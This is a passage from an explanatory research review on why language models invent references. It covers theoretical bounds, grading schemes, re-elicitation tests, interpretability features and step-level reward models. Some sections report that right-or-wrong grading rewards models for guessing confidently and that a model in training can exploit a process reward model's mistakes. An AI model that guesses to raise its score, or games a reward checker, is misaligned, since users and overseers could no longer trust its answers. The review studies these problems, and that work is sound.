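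Miao and Kearns then tried to reduce the errors by deliberately making small language models overconfident. They fine-tuned one, T5-Small, on made-up biographies and repeated 5% of them ten times towards the end. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. But late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more. They improved, by 8–10%, only when the repetition came first. Miao and Kearns did not test how repetition affects tasks that depend on a rule, such as adding 17 and 38. It could plausibly harm them, because it encourages memorising particular examples.

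### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" to mean the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. They show that, under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates will with high probability also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration is therefore not enough to avoid these errors. A larger training set does not by itself solve the problem either, as long as the model continues to innovate.

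The result assumes that unseen true statements look like unseen false ones. It does not carry over to arithmetic, where a rule separates true sums from false ones, including those the model has not seen. The assumption is much more realistic for references. A model that combines a plausible title, author and journal in a new way will almost never describe a real paper, so the innovation people want from a model doing mathematics produces fabricated references in a bibliography.

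### Whether references have to go wrong

Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are avoidable. People publish papers to have them noticed, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on the author's CV, the institution's website and several indexes. Apart from references to very recent work, few would therefore appear exactly once in a large training set. Because the share that appears only once is low, the bound requires few errors or none.

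Statistics doesn't force errors in arithmetic either, since a model can learn the rule. Under this theory, developers could train away both kinds of error, but probably by different means. A model that learns to add can handle sums it has never seen, but learning one paper's page numbers doesn't help it with another's. For references, Kalai and Vempala suggest changing pretraining or letting the model consult a database of facts as it writes, which would help even if the database came entirely from the training data.

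Kalai and Vempala suspect that models invent references so often because they have limited capacity and must store a great deal besides bibliographies in their parameters. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to store publication records, but neither paper tests its explanation.

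The argument about repetition also has a gap, because a paper's title may appear on dozens of websites while its issue and page numbers appear on very few. Kalai and Vempala extend their bound to several types of fact, each with its own once-only share, so one could treat titles and page numbers separately. The bound might then be close to zero for titles and well above zero for page numbers. Court rulings may also differ from papers, since nobody has much reason to advertise a routine ruling.

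### From writing statements to judging them

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, by Kalai, Vempala and two other researchers, extends the theory to prompts, "I don't know" answers, and errors unrelated to rare facts. Its central idea is that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training source and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is then:

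error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small.

If a model has never seen a person's birthday and has no other information about it, it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It is right about the 364 false dates and wrong about the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the model's error rate on the test is 0.5. The theorem gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 = 0.997. If the model has to write a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 0.997.

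The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each wrong date makes up 1/728 of the test, but a model that accepts it must write it with a probability above 1/364, more than twice that share. The test also gives valid statements half the weight they have in real text.

For arbitrary facts, the paper again finds that the error rate is at least about the share of training examples whose question appears only once, minus some corrections. The new version suits birthdays better because the term for the ratio of true to false statements is now 2/364. In the older bound it was 300/364, or 0.82, which made the bound useless. But the correction for chance is larger, so the theorem gives a useful bound only for very large training sets. The correction is 0.90 with 10,000 examples and about 0.015 with 100 million.

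A model can also fail the test because it represents something badly. OpenAI gives the example of counting the letter D in DEEPSEEK. A model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D.

Kalai and colleagues put invented references in this same category of poor representation, but a reference can't be worked out the way a letter count can. R1 could count the letters because it knew how to spell the word, and the count follows from the spelling. In the 2025 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. Reasoning step by step would not have produced the right title from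 the words of the question.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers can teach a model to say "I don't know". OpenAI argues that developers have too little reason to do this, because most tests treat that answer as a failure. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth might score it lower than a helpful answer with factual errors. Under such grading, guessing earns a higher average score than admitting ignorance (see the first section).

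Two of OpenAI's models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The percentages come from Kalai and colleagues.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. If each wrong answer costs a point, o4-mini scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

The proposed remedy is to tell the model in the question how sure it should be before answering, and to set the penalty to match. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). A model with probability p of being right can then expect

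p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should not.

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Compared with the models' ordinary answers, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four under ordinary grading, GPT-5's from 49% to 42%, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the safeguard raised all four scores, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.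 With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if it had answered nothing, even though the question stated the rule.

This shows that whether a safeguard looks worthwhile can depend on the choice of score. The researchers changed the instructions and the scoring but did not retrain the models, and they asked for short facts, so their results don't establish that different grading would lead to fewer invented references.

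### Objections and replies

Some writers argue that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI replies that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed list of questions, say "I don't know" to the rest, and never hallucinate. Its theorems instead show that a model without errors cannot be calibrated in the pretraining sense. The reply is correct, but an example of a useful model would make it more persuasive.

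*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 made-up species names and let them answer "NA" if they didn't know a species. GPT-5-nano recognised 99.5% of the names as unknown, while Llama 3.2 3B classified 92% of them as if the species existed. Models can evidently learn to avoid most errors of this kind, at least when the question allows an answer such as "NA".

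Better tools do not remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI notes that when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favours making something up. Kalai and colleagues concede that their own remedy is limited because users rarely say how confident a model should be. A model might learn to be careful when a question includes a penalty for wrong answers but keep guessing when it does not.

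### A test with 100 references

If most references appear more than once in the training data, a model should often have seen them enough times to get them right. Niimi (2025) tested this in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* by asking GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checking the 100 references by hand. Only 15 were completely right. Another 68 pointed to a real paper but had at least one wrong detail, four times as many as the 17 that were invented.

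Niimi used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its record appears in the training data. For 81 references to real papers, he measured how similar the generated record was to the true one, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). On the fitted line, doubling the citations adds about 0.06 to the similarity, whether from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

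He also reports that recall begins to improve markedly at around 90 citations, the midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve, and concludes that the model reproduces records almost word for word above 1,248 citations. The second claim is too strong, because 1,248 is only the lowest citation count among the near-perfect records, and Niimi's own examples of errors include papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. A safer conclusion is that near-perfect recall was possible from about 1,200 citations upwards but not assured.

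Among the 68 partly wrong records, the accuracy of titles and first authors improved earliest as citations increased. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong until about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers improved only weakly. This fits the idea that people repeat titles across the web but give full details mostly in reference lists.

The accuracy of the year showed no relation to how often a paper was cited, and Niimi infers that the model guesses a plausible year for the topic. A simpler explanation may be the prompt, which specified recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. The four faulty references that Niimi compares with the true records are all dated 2023. In the biomedical audit by Topaz and colleagues, models that found a real paper usually got its year right, so models can evidently learn years.

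Some errors came from mixing up famous papers. One reference combined the author list from the well-known paper on generative adversarial networks with a title that sounds like a survey of the subject. More repetition would not obviously prevent this, since both kinds of paper already appeared many times in the training data.

The study covers one model, one field and 100 references, and citation counts are only a rough guide to what was in the training data. Still, papers with hundreds or thousands of citations surely appeared more than once in that data. Imperfect storage, rather than Kalai and Vempala's bound, explains why GPT-4.1 got them wrong.

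### Records and inferences

Even good recall of each detail leaves many references wrong. Suppose a reference has five fields (authors, title, year, journal and pages) and the model recalls each with a probability of 0.9. If the fields are independent, the whole reference is right with a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of recalling each of a reference's five details correctly. If errors in the details were independent, it would get the whole reference right 59% of the time. They are probably not independent, because a model that recalls one detail of a paper correctly is more likely to recall the others. The share of wholly correct references could therefore range from 50%, if no two errors fell on the same reference, to 90%, if the errors always fell on the same ones. Under a penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence,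 a model with a 59% chance of getting everything right should not give the full reference, but it could give the title alone, which has a 90% chance of being right.

A calculation of five steps, each with a 0.9 chance of being right, also succeeds only 59% of the time. But the model can then check its steps. In the sum from the first section, it can reread 340 + 68 and see that the answer is 408, not 398. If rereading catches half of the errors and adds none, each step becomes 95% reliable and the whole calculation 77%. A process reward can encourage such checks, because the premises they need are already in the text.

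The other details in a bibliographic record seldom determine a missing one. For example, a paper's first page cannot be worked out from its authors and title. There are exceptions, such as conference proceedings that publish one volume a year, where the year determines the volume. Niimi's faulty reference for the paper on Switch Transformers gives volume 36 of the NeurIPS proceedings and the year 2023. The volume and year agree, so a consistency check would have passed the reference, even though the paper appeared in a journal in 2022.

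Reasoning may still help a model choose which references to give, as the comparison of GPT-5.5 at low and high effort suggested. If the prompt includes the true record, the model can also check its reference against it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given. Reasoning can also help a model avoid citing a paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, but only if the model has the paper's text or remembers it well enough.

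Kalai and Vempala end by comparing a made-up book title with an inequality, such as 17 < 124398, that nobody has written down before. People know that they may produce the inequality from a rule but not the title, and Kalai and Vempala think that models could represent the same distinction. If training on reasoning strengthened that distinction, a model might fabricate fewer references without learning any new records.

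## Experiments that separate missing knowledge from misused knowledge

Reasoning cannot supply a fact that a model never stored, so training in reasoning should help mainly where a model misuses knowledge it has. To estimate how many errors such training could fix, researchers need a way to tell misused knowledge from missing knowledge.

Few papers on hallucination check whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 conference papers from 2021 to 2025 with "hallucination" in the title and examined 31 of them in detail. About 14 of the 31 concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but about 10 of those 14 had never tested whether different wording would remove the error. Yet when they surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on such papers, 79% counted the difference between lacking a fact and misapplying it among the most important ways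 to classify hallucinations.

### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues call their test from the first section re-elicitation. They repeat a question that got a wrong answer, and they label the error a semantic illusion if any repeat gets the right answer. If every repeat gets a confident wrong answer, they label it a confabulation. If no repeat gets the right answer but at least one gets an answer that expresses doubt, they label it expressed uncertainty.

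The test would ask for the botanist's date of birth in up to 30 paraphrases, combining each with three instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and five settings for picking tokens. That makes up to 450 attempts (30 × 3 × 5). If even one produced 19 August 1824, the original error would count as a semantic illusion.

The test used two fairly small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. The questions came from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The models had no documents to consult, so a right answer had to come from their parameters.

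Labels based on about ten paraphrases already agree with those based on all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The settings for picking tokens had little effect on the labels. Llama's answers had the same wording across settings only 34% of the time, but their labels matched 85% of the time.

Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable, but a model could still reach it by luck. A model that picks at random from 20 plausible answers has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 30 independent tries, so some semantic illusions may be cases where the model lacks the fact. Most are probably not single lucky guesses, though. Gemma answered the median illusion correctly on 17% of paraphrases and Llama on 13%, or about five and four times in 30. A random choice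 among 20 answers would be right 1.5 times on average. Luck would matter much less with references, because a random guess almost never produces the title of a real paper.

### What 14 methods could correct

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Some change how the model picks its tokens or read its internal state as it writes. Others check a finished answer, for example by sampling several more answers and looking for contradictions. Three use outside knowledge. Each method was given only the original question, without the labels.

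The table shows how common each label was with ten paraphrases and how the methods based on uncertainty estimates performed. A second round of labelling added a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with the added instruction | 4% | 64% | 32% |
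| Detected errors that the methods corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| The same, with the added instruction | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |
| Errors that the methods missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| The same, with the added instruction | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

On average, the methods corrected semantic illusions about seven and a half times as often as confabulations, but results varied widely between methods. For confabulations, the mean correction rate was 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points, so some methods must have corrected almost none.

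The methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, while the others corrected few or none. Even these methods did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that outside knowledge helps only if it contains the fact the model lacks, which would also apply to systems that look up references. NoVo, one of the other methods, corrected a few confabulations, but it ranks a list of candidate answers that may have included the right one.

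The added instruction had the largest effect of any change tested. It cut confabulations from 36% to 4% of errors, and most of the other errors became expressed uncertainty. The models might still not admit ignorance in most such cases in ordinary use, because ten paraphrases and five settings give a model 50 chances to say "I don't know", and one is enough to change the label. The comparison also leaves out how many right answers the instruction would have turned into "I don't know". Still, for most of the facts these models lacked, the instruction could elicit some sign that they didn't know, without any training.

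The remaining confabulations were harder to catch, and the uncertainty-based methods missed half of them. Methods that look for doubt in an answer's wording did worst on confabulations, as expected, because those answers express no doubt. Of the uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's internal state did best.

### An objection about circularity

One could object that the main result is true by definition. A confabulation is an error that rewording and resampling cannot correct, so methods that reword and resample are bound to fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the rewordings only to assign labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that do no rewording, such as those that act on the model's internal state.

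The reply addresses the objection that the labels determined the result in advance, but a milder version of the objection remains. A question that a model gets wrong in hundreds of attempts is hard for that model, and any method that draws on the model's own memory will probably struggle with it. The gap could then reflect a gradual scale of difficulty, with no sharp line between missing and misused knowledge. Two findings fit this reading. Most semantic illusions were answered correctly in only a small share of attempts, and methods with outside knowledge also did worse on confabulations. A developer may not need to settle the matter, since rewording takes little effort and still shows which errors a model could correct unaided.

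A more serious limit for this report is that none of the questions asked for a reference. None of the 14 methods trained a model with rewards for its reasoning steps, either. Researchers could run the same test on bibliographies, where errors in different parts of one record might get different labels. In Niimi's sample, GPT-4.1 recalled titles far better than page numbers, so a wrong title might often be a semantic illusion and a wrong page number a confabulation.

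### Sorting errors by certainty as well

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) drew the same distinction by first testing what a model knows. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each question six times. They treated a fact as stored if all six answers were right and as missing if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

They then repeated the questions whose answers each model had stored, using prompts that imitated an unsure user, contained typing errors, or told the model to be accurate. Depending on the model, prompt and question set, 4–14% of the answers were now wrong. For instance, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

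To check that these errors really differed from missing facts, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it runs:

new state = old state + α × (average state for right answers − average state for wrong answers)

Here α sets the steering strength. Steering supplies no facts, so it should work only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13–21% of errors where the answer was stored and 5–7% where it was not. The few successes in the second group may be lucky guesses, or facts the model had stored but did not produce in six attempts. Steering also left about four in five errors on stored facts uncorrected, so errors that are correctable in principle can still be hard to correct.

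The two studies agree on the main point but separate missing knowledge from misused knowledge differently. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in only one of 30 paraphrases. Kim and colleagues would call its error a semantic illusion. Simhi and colleagues, who give the model six attempts at one wording, would probably see six wrong answers and conclude that the fact is missing. Estimates of how many errors better reasoning could fix therefore depend heavily on the test.

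Simhi and colleagues also sort errors by how certain the model is, which gives four groups.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer stored | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Right answer not stored | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The study measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers to the same question. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on facts the model had stored came with high certainty. Methods that make a model abstain when it is unsure did well on average but poorly on these high-certainty errors. Fine-tuning a model for chat seems to make the problem worse. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

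Models may be uncertain about many of the references they invent. In the audits by Naser and by Xu and colleagues, models tended to change their invented references when asked again, whereas a model that is certain of a wrong answer would repeat it. If models are uncertain about these references, a fix that taught them to act on their uncertainty could prevent a good share of invented references but would miss many confident factual errors.

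### Features that mark familiar names

A model can act on its uncertainty only if it has some internal sign of it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a simpler network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. People can often tell from examples what a feature responds to.

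The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong. They then looked for features that separated known from unknown names across all four types. One feature responded to known names, including LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to unknown ones, including an invented player called Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

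These features influence whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller chat model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed the feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

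The researchers found the features in the pretrained model, before fine-tuning, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning had apparently connected refusals to an existing signal. This makes some transfer of training more plausible. If one signal covers players, films, cities and songs, a model that learns to use it for films might also use it for songs. However, the experiment did not include references or mathematics, and Ferrando and colleagues caution that the signal may be specific to recalling facts.

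A model can also have the signal but fail to use it. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. A separate feature, which responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, predicted errors somewhat better. Its strength before an answer distinguished wrong answers from right ones about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

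### A known author and a paper by someone else

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced its role in a faulty reference. They built a simplified copy of the model from 30 million features, mapped which features affected which, and checked the resulting diagrams by turning features up or down in the real model.

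Their diagrams suggest that Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features turns on whenever a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and topics switch it off. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar-name features suppressed the "can't answer" group and Haiku answered basketball. The name Michael Batkin did not suppress the group, so Haiku replied that it could find no definite record of him. When the researchers turned on the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

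The researchers next asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one.

The ImageNet paper is real but Karpathy did not write it, so this is a corrupted reference. Lindsey and colleagues found that Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features. When they suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It seems to have treated familiarity with the author as knowledge of his papers.

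If this mechanism is common, models would answer "I don't know" about obscure researchers but attribute made-up papers to famous ones, where readers are less likely to question a plausible title. Naser's audit did find many made-up titles attached to real researchers. A model might avoid the error by checking whether it can recall a particular paper or only the person. Training in reasoning could conceivably encourage this check, but algebra exercises would give little practice at it because they rarely involve names.

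Results for two researchers' names are weak evidence for a general mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. They also had to make large changes to the features to get clear effects, and turning on the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. They have probably found only part of what controls these answers.

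### Whether one error detector works on several kinds of error

If factual and mathematical errors produce a common pattern inside a model, a detector trained on one should also catch the other. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers without changing the model. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the current token is part of an error.

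The best evidence for a shared signal comes from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations, including answers to prompts that asked for references or discussed court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each item and marked whether it could find support, and the probes used these marks as labels.

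On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe scored 0.87, and a version that also adjusts the model slightly scored 0.90. The score is the chance that a method rates a random unsupported item as more suspicious than a random supported one. A standard alternative, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71. The labels contained mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

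The probes were trained only on unsupported names, dates and similar items, but Obeso and colleagues report that they also effectively detected wrong answers to mathematics problems. In this case, detection transferred from factual to mathematical errors without new labels. The training data already included examples of citations, however, so the probes' success on citations is reuse of a method rather than transfer from other errors.

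Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, also found that a model's internal state contains information about whether its answer is right. But their detectors failed to generalise from one dataset to another, and they concluded that models represent truthfulness in several ways rather than through one universal signal.

Later results suggest that the training data may explain part of the disagreement. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers worked well on short trivia questions, while probes trained on short answers did poorly on long ones. A probe trained on one narrow set of questions may learn cues specific to that set. Simhi and colleagues trained probes on errors from one style of prompt and tested them on other styles, and performance fell by less than five points. All their questions were trivia, though, so the result shows that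 a detector can still work when the wording changes, but it is little evidence that one would work on a different task.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could flag invented items in text written by other models, so it cannot rely entirely on the writing model's own uncertainty. It may respond to the text itself, for example to a suspiciously specific detail, or to what the model reading the text has learned about the subject. A probe that flags wrong answers in mathematics might detect the faulty step or only the difficulty of the problem. A probe that detects only difficulty could still provide a useful warning, but it would be weak evidence that invented references and faulty algebra have the same cause.

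The direction of the test also matters. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on invented items and tested it on mathematics. To learn whether progress on reasoning helps with references, one would train a probe on wrong steps in mathematics and test it on invented citations. That might not work even though the reverse does, just as probes trained on short answers did poorly on long ones.

Even a perfect shared detector would not correct errors by itself. A system could use it to decide when to abstain, which Obeso and colleagues tried as a proof of concept, or when to look something up. Experiments on calibration and abstention more directly address whether a model learns in training to respond to such a signal on its own.

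### Errors that spread through similar wording

Training can carry bad effects from one task to another. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, using 3,000 fictional people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They used further pretraining to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the facts about 2,000 of these people, and left the other 1,000 unknown to it.

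They then fine-tuned copies of the model to answer questions. For one copy, all the questions were about people whose facts the model had learned in pretraining. For the other copies, the questions about one type of fact, such as universities, were about people it had not learned about. They tested every copy on a further group of people whose facts the model had learned in pretraining, so any extra errors on this test were errors of misused knowledge.

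Training on unknown universities more than halved the accuracy of answers about known universities. It also somewhat reduced accuracy on other types of fact and on real-world questions drawn from Wikidata. Accuracy fell further when every example of a type was unknown than when some were known, even if the total number of unknown examples was the same. The model may have learned that questions of this form call for an answer it does not have, and so learned to guess.

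The researchers repeated the experiment with short reasoning tasks, such as asking whether two people had studied subjects in the same field. Training on one of these tasks with unknown people reduced performance most on that same task, but it reduced performance on simple factual questions more than on other reasoning tasks. Training on reasoning can therefore affect factual recall, and in this case it made recall worse.

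To find out how the harm spreads, Dang and colleagues wrote four variants of each reasoning task, changing its wording, its meaning or both. The table shows how much accuracy fell on each variant after training on the original task with unknown people. Overlap is the share of a variant's tokens that also appear in the original.

| Wording | Meaning | Overlap | Fall in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
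| Same | Same | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| Similar | Same | 0.97 | 18.8 |
| Similar | Different | 0.89 | 16.6 |
| Different | Same | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Different | Different | 0.52 | 5.9 |

Changing the wording reduced the harm by 11–12 points, while changing the meaning reduced it by only 1–2. Even that small reduction may come partly from wording, since the variants with a different meaning also shared fewer tokens with the original.

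If improvements spread the way damage did in the experiment, training a model on algebra would do little for its bibliographies, because the two look so different on the page. This is only a conjecture, since the experiment measured only the spread of damage, and improvements may spread differently. Most of the work also used one very small model, although Dang and colleagues confirmed their key findings on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

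They trace the damage to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier token. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. This makes sense, because a name doesn't help the model answer if it has stored nothing about the person. When the researchers added a penalty for changes in the attention layers, accuracy recovered considerably on the same type of fact and on the Wikidata questions. But attention to names in the Wikidata questions fell even further under the penalty, so reduced attention to names cannot fully explain the damage.

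A better remedy was to end the training with facts the model already knew. Dang and colleagues started with a worst case, in which the model knew none of the fine-tuning facts, and then made known facts the last 20% of the training data. The resulting model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and slightly more accurate on the Wikidata questions. The order mattered, because the same examples worked less well when shuffled.

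The repair also reduced errors on types of fact that the final batch did not include, which is a modest form of transfer. But the model had already learned every fact on which it improved, and the repair only restored its ability to use them.

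## Training experiments with rewards for reasoning steps

Dang and colleagues changed how well a model used its facts by training it on something else. Developers who want better reasoning train models on a much larger scale, using reinforcement learning that rewards right answers or sound steps. Several teams have measured how this training affects factual errors, but their results conflict. None of the teams counted invented references, so the evidence on those is indirect.

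### The 2023 step checker

Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, along with the correct final answers but no worked solutions to compare against. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. In nearly all the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the labels for a wrong solution showed where the first mistake was but didn't cover the steps after it.

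For labeling, the researchers mostly chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer but scored highly under their current reward model. They estimate that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

The reward model they trained on these labels gives each step a probability of being correct. The score of a solution is the product:

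score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so one doubtful step can make the whole score low. A solution whose three steps get 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, for example, scores 0.56. When the reward model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, its pick was correct for 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained only on final answers did worse at every number of solutions tried, and only slightly better than taking the most common answer.

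The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which made the comparison unfair. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues therefore replaced the human labellers with the large reward model and trained every small reward model on the same solutions. Training on step labels still gave better results at every amount of data. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found no such advantage in grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference to the smaller amount of step feedback in the earlier study.

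They also tried the large reward models on recent exams that the models could not have seen in training. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method picked a correct solution.

| Exam | Questions | Outcome rewards | Process rewards | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
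| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics) | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

On physics and chemistry alone, process rewards score about 83% and outcome rewards about 73%. Nobody had labelled any steps in chemistry, so the step checker carried over to a new subject. But the errors it had to detect were still of much the same kind, since these exam problems mostly require calculations from given information and standard formulas.

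Even in mathematics, the reward model could miss errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The solution counted 5 favourable outcomes out of 30, but there are 10, because Bob could return either of the two balls of the colour he received. The reward model missed this error, although finding it required only the problem and the solution.

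*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that later tests found process reward models typically fail on mathematics harder than MATH and the grade-school set GSM8K. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a process reward model only predicts whether a step is right, so a model in training can learn to exploit its mistakes. A program that checks the step is harder to exploit.

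### An invented source in a five-step answer

Suppose a user says that 5% of a town's 2,000 commuters cycle to work, and asks how many would cycle if the town built a protected lane. The model answers in five steps, and the third cites a study that does not exist. The table shows scores that a step checker might give. In the middle column, the model also makes an arithmetic error in step 4, writing that 40% of 100 is 4.

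| Step | No catalogue | No catalogue, slip in step 4 | With a catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The town has 2,000 commuters, and 5% cycle. | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2. So 100 people cycle now. | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3. Smith (2014) found that a protected lane raises cycling by 40%. | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 4. 40% of 100 is 40. | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 5. So about 140 people would cycle. | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
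| Product | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Without a catalogue, the checker catches the slip but passes the fabricated citation in step 3. The citation has a common surname and a believable year and effect, and it moves the answer forward, which earns a positive label under the 2023 rules. A human labeller without a library would probably pass it too. Checking the catalogue exposes the Smith citation only because the study does not exist, so it would not catch a real study cited for a claim it does not support.

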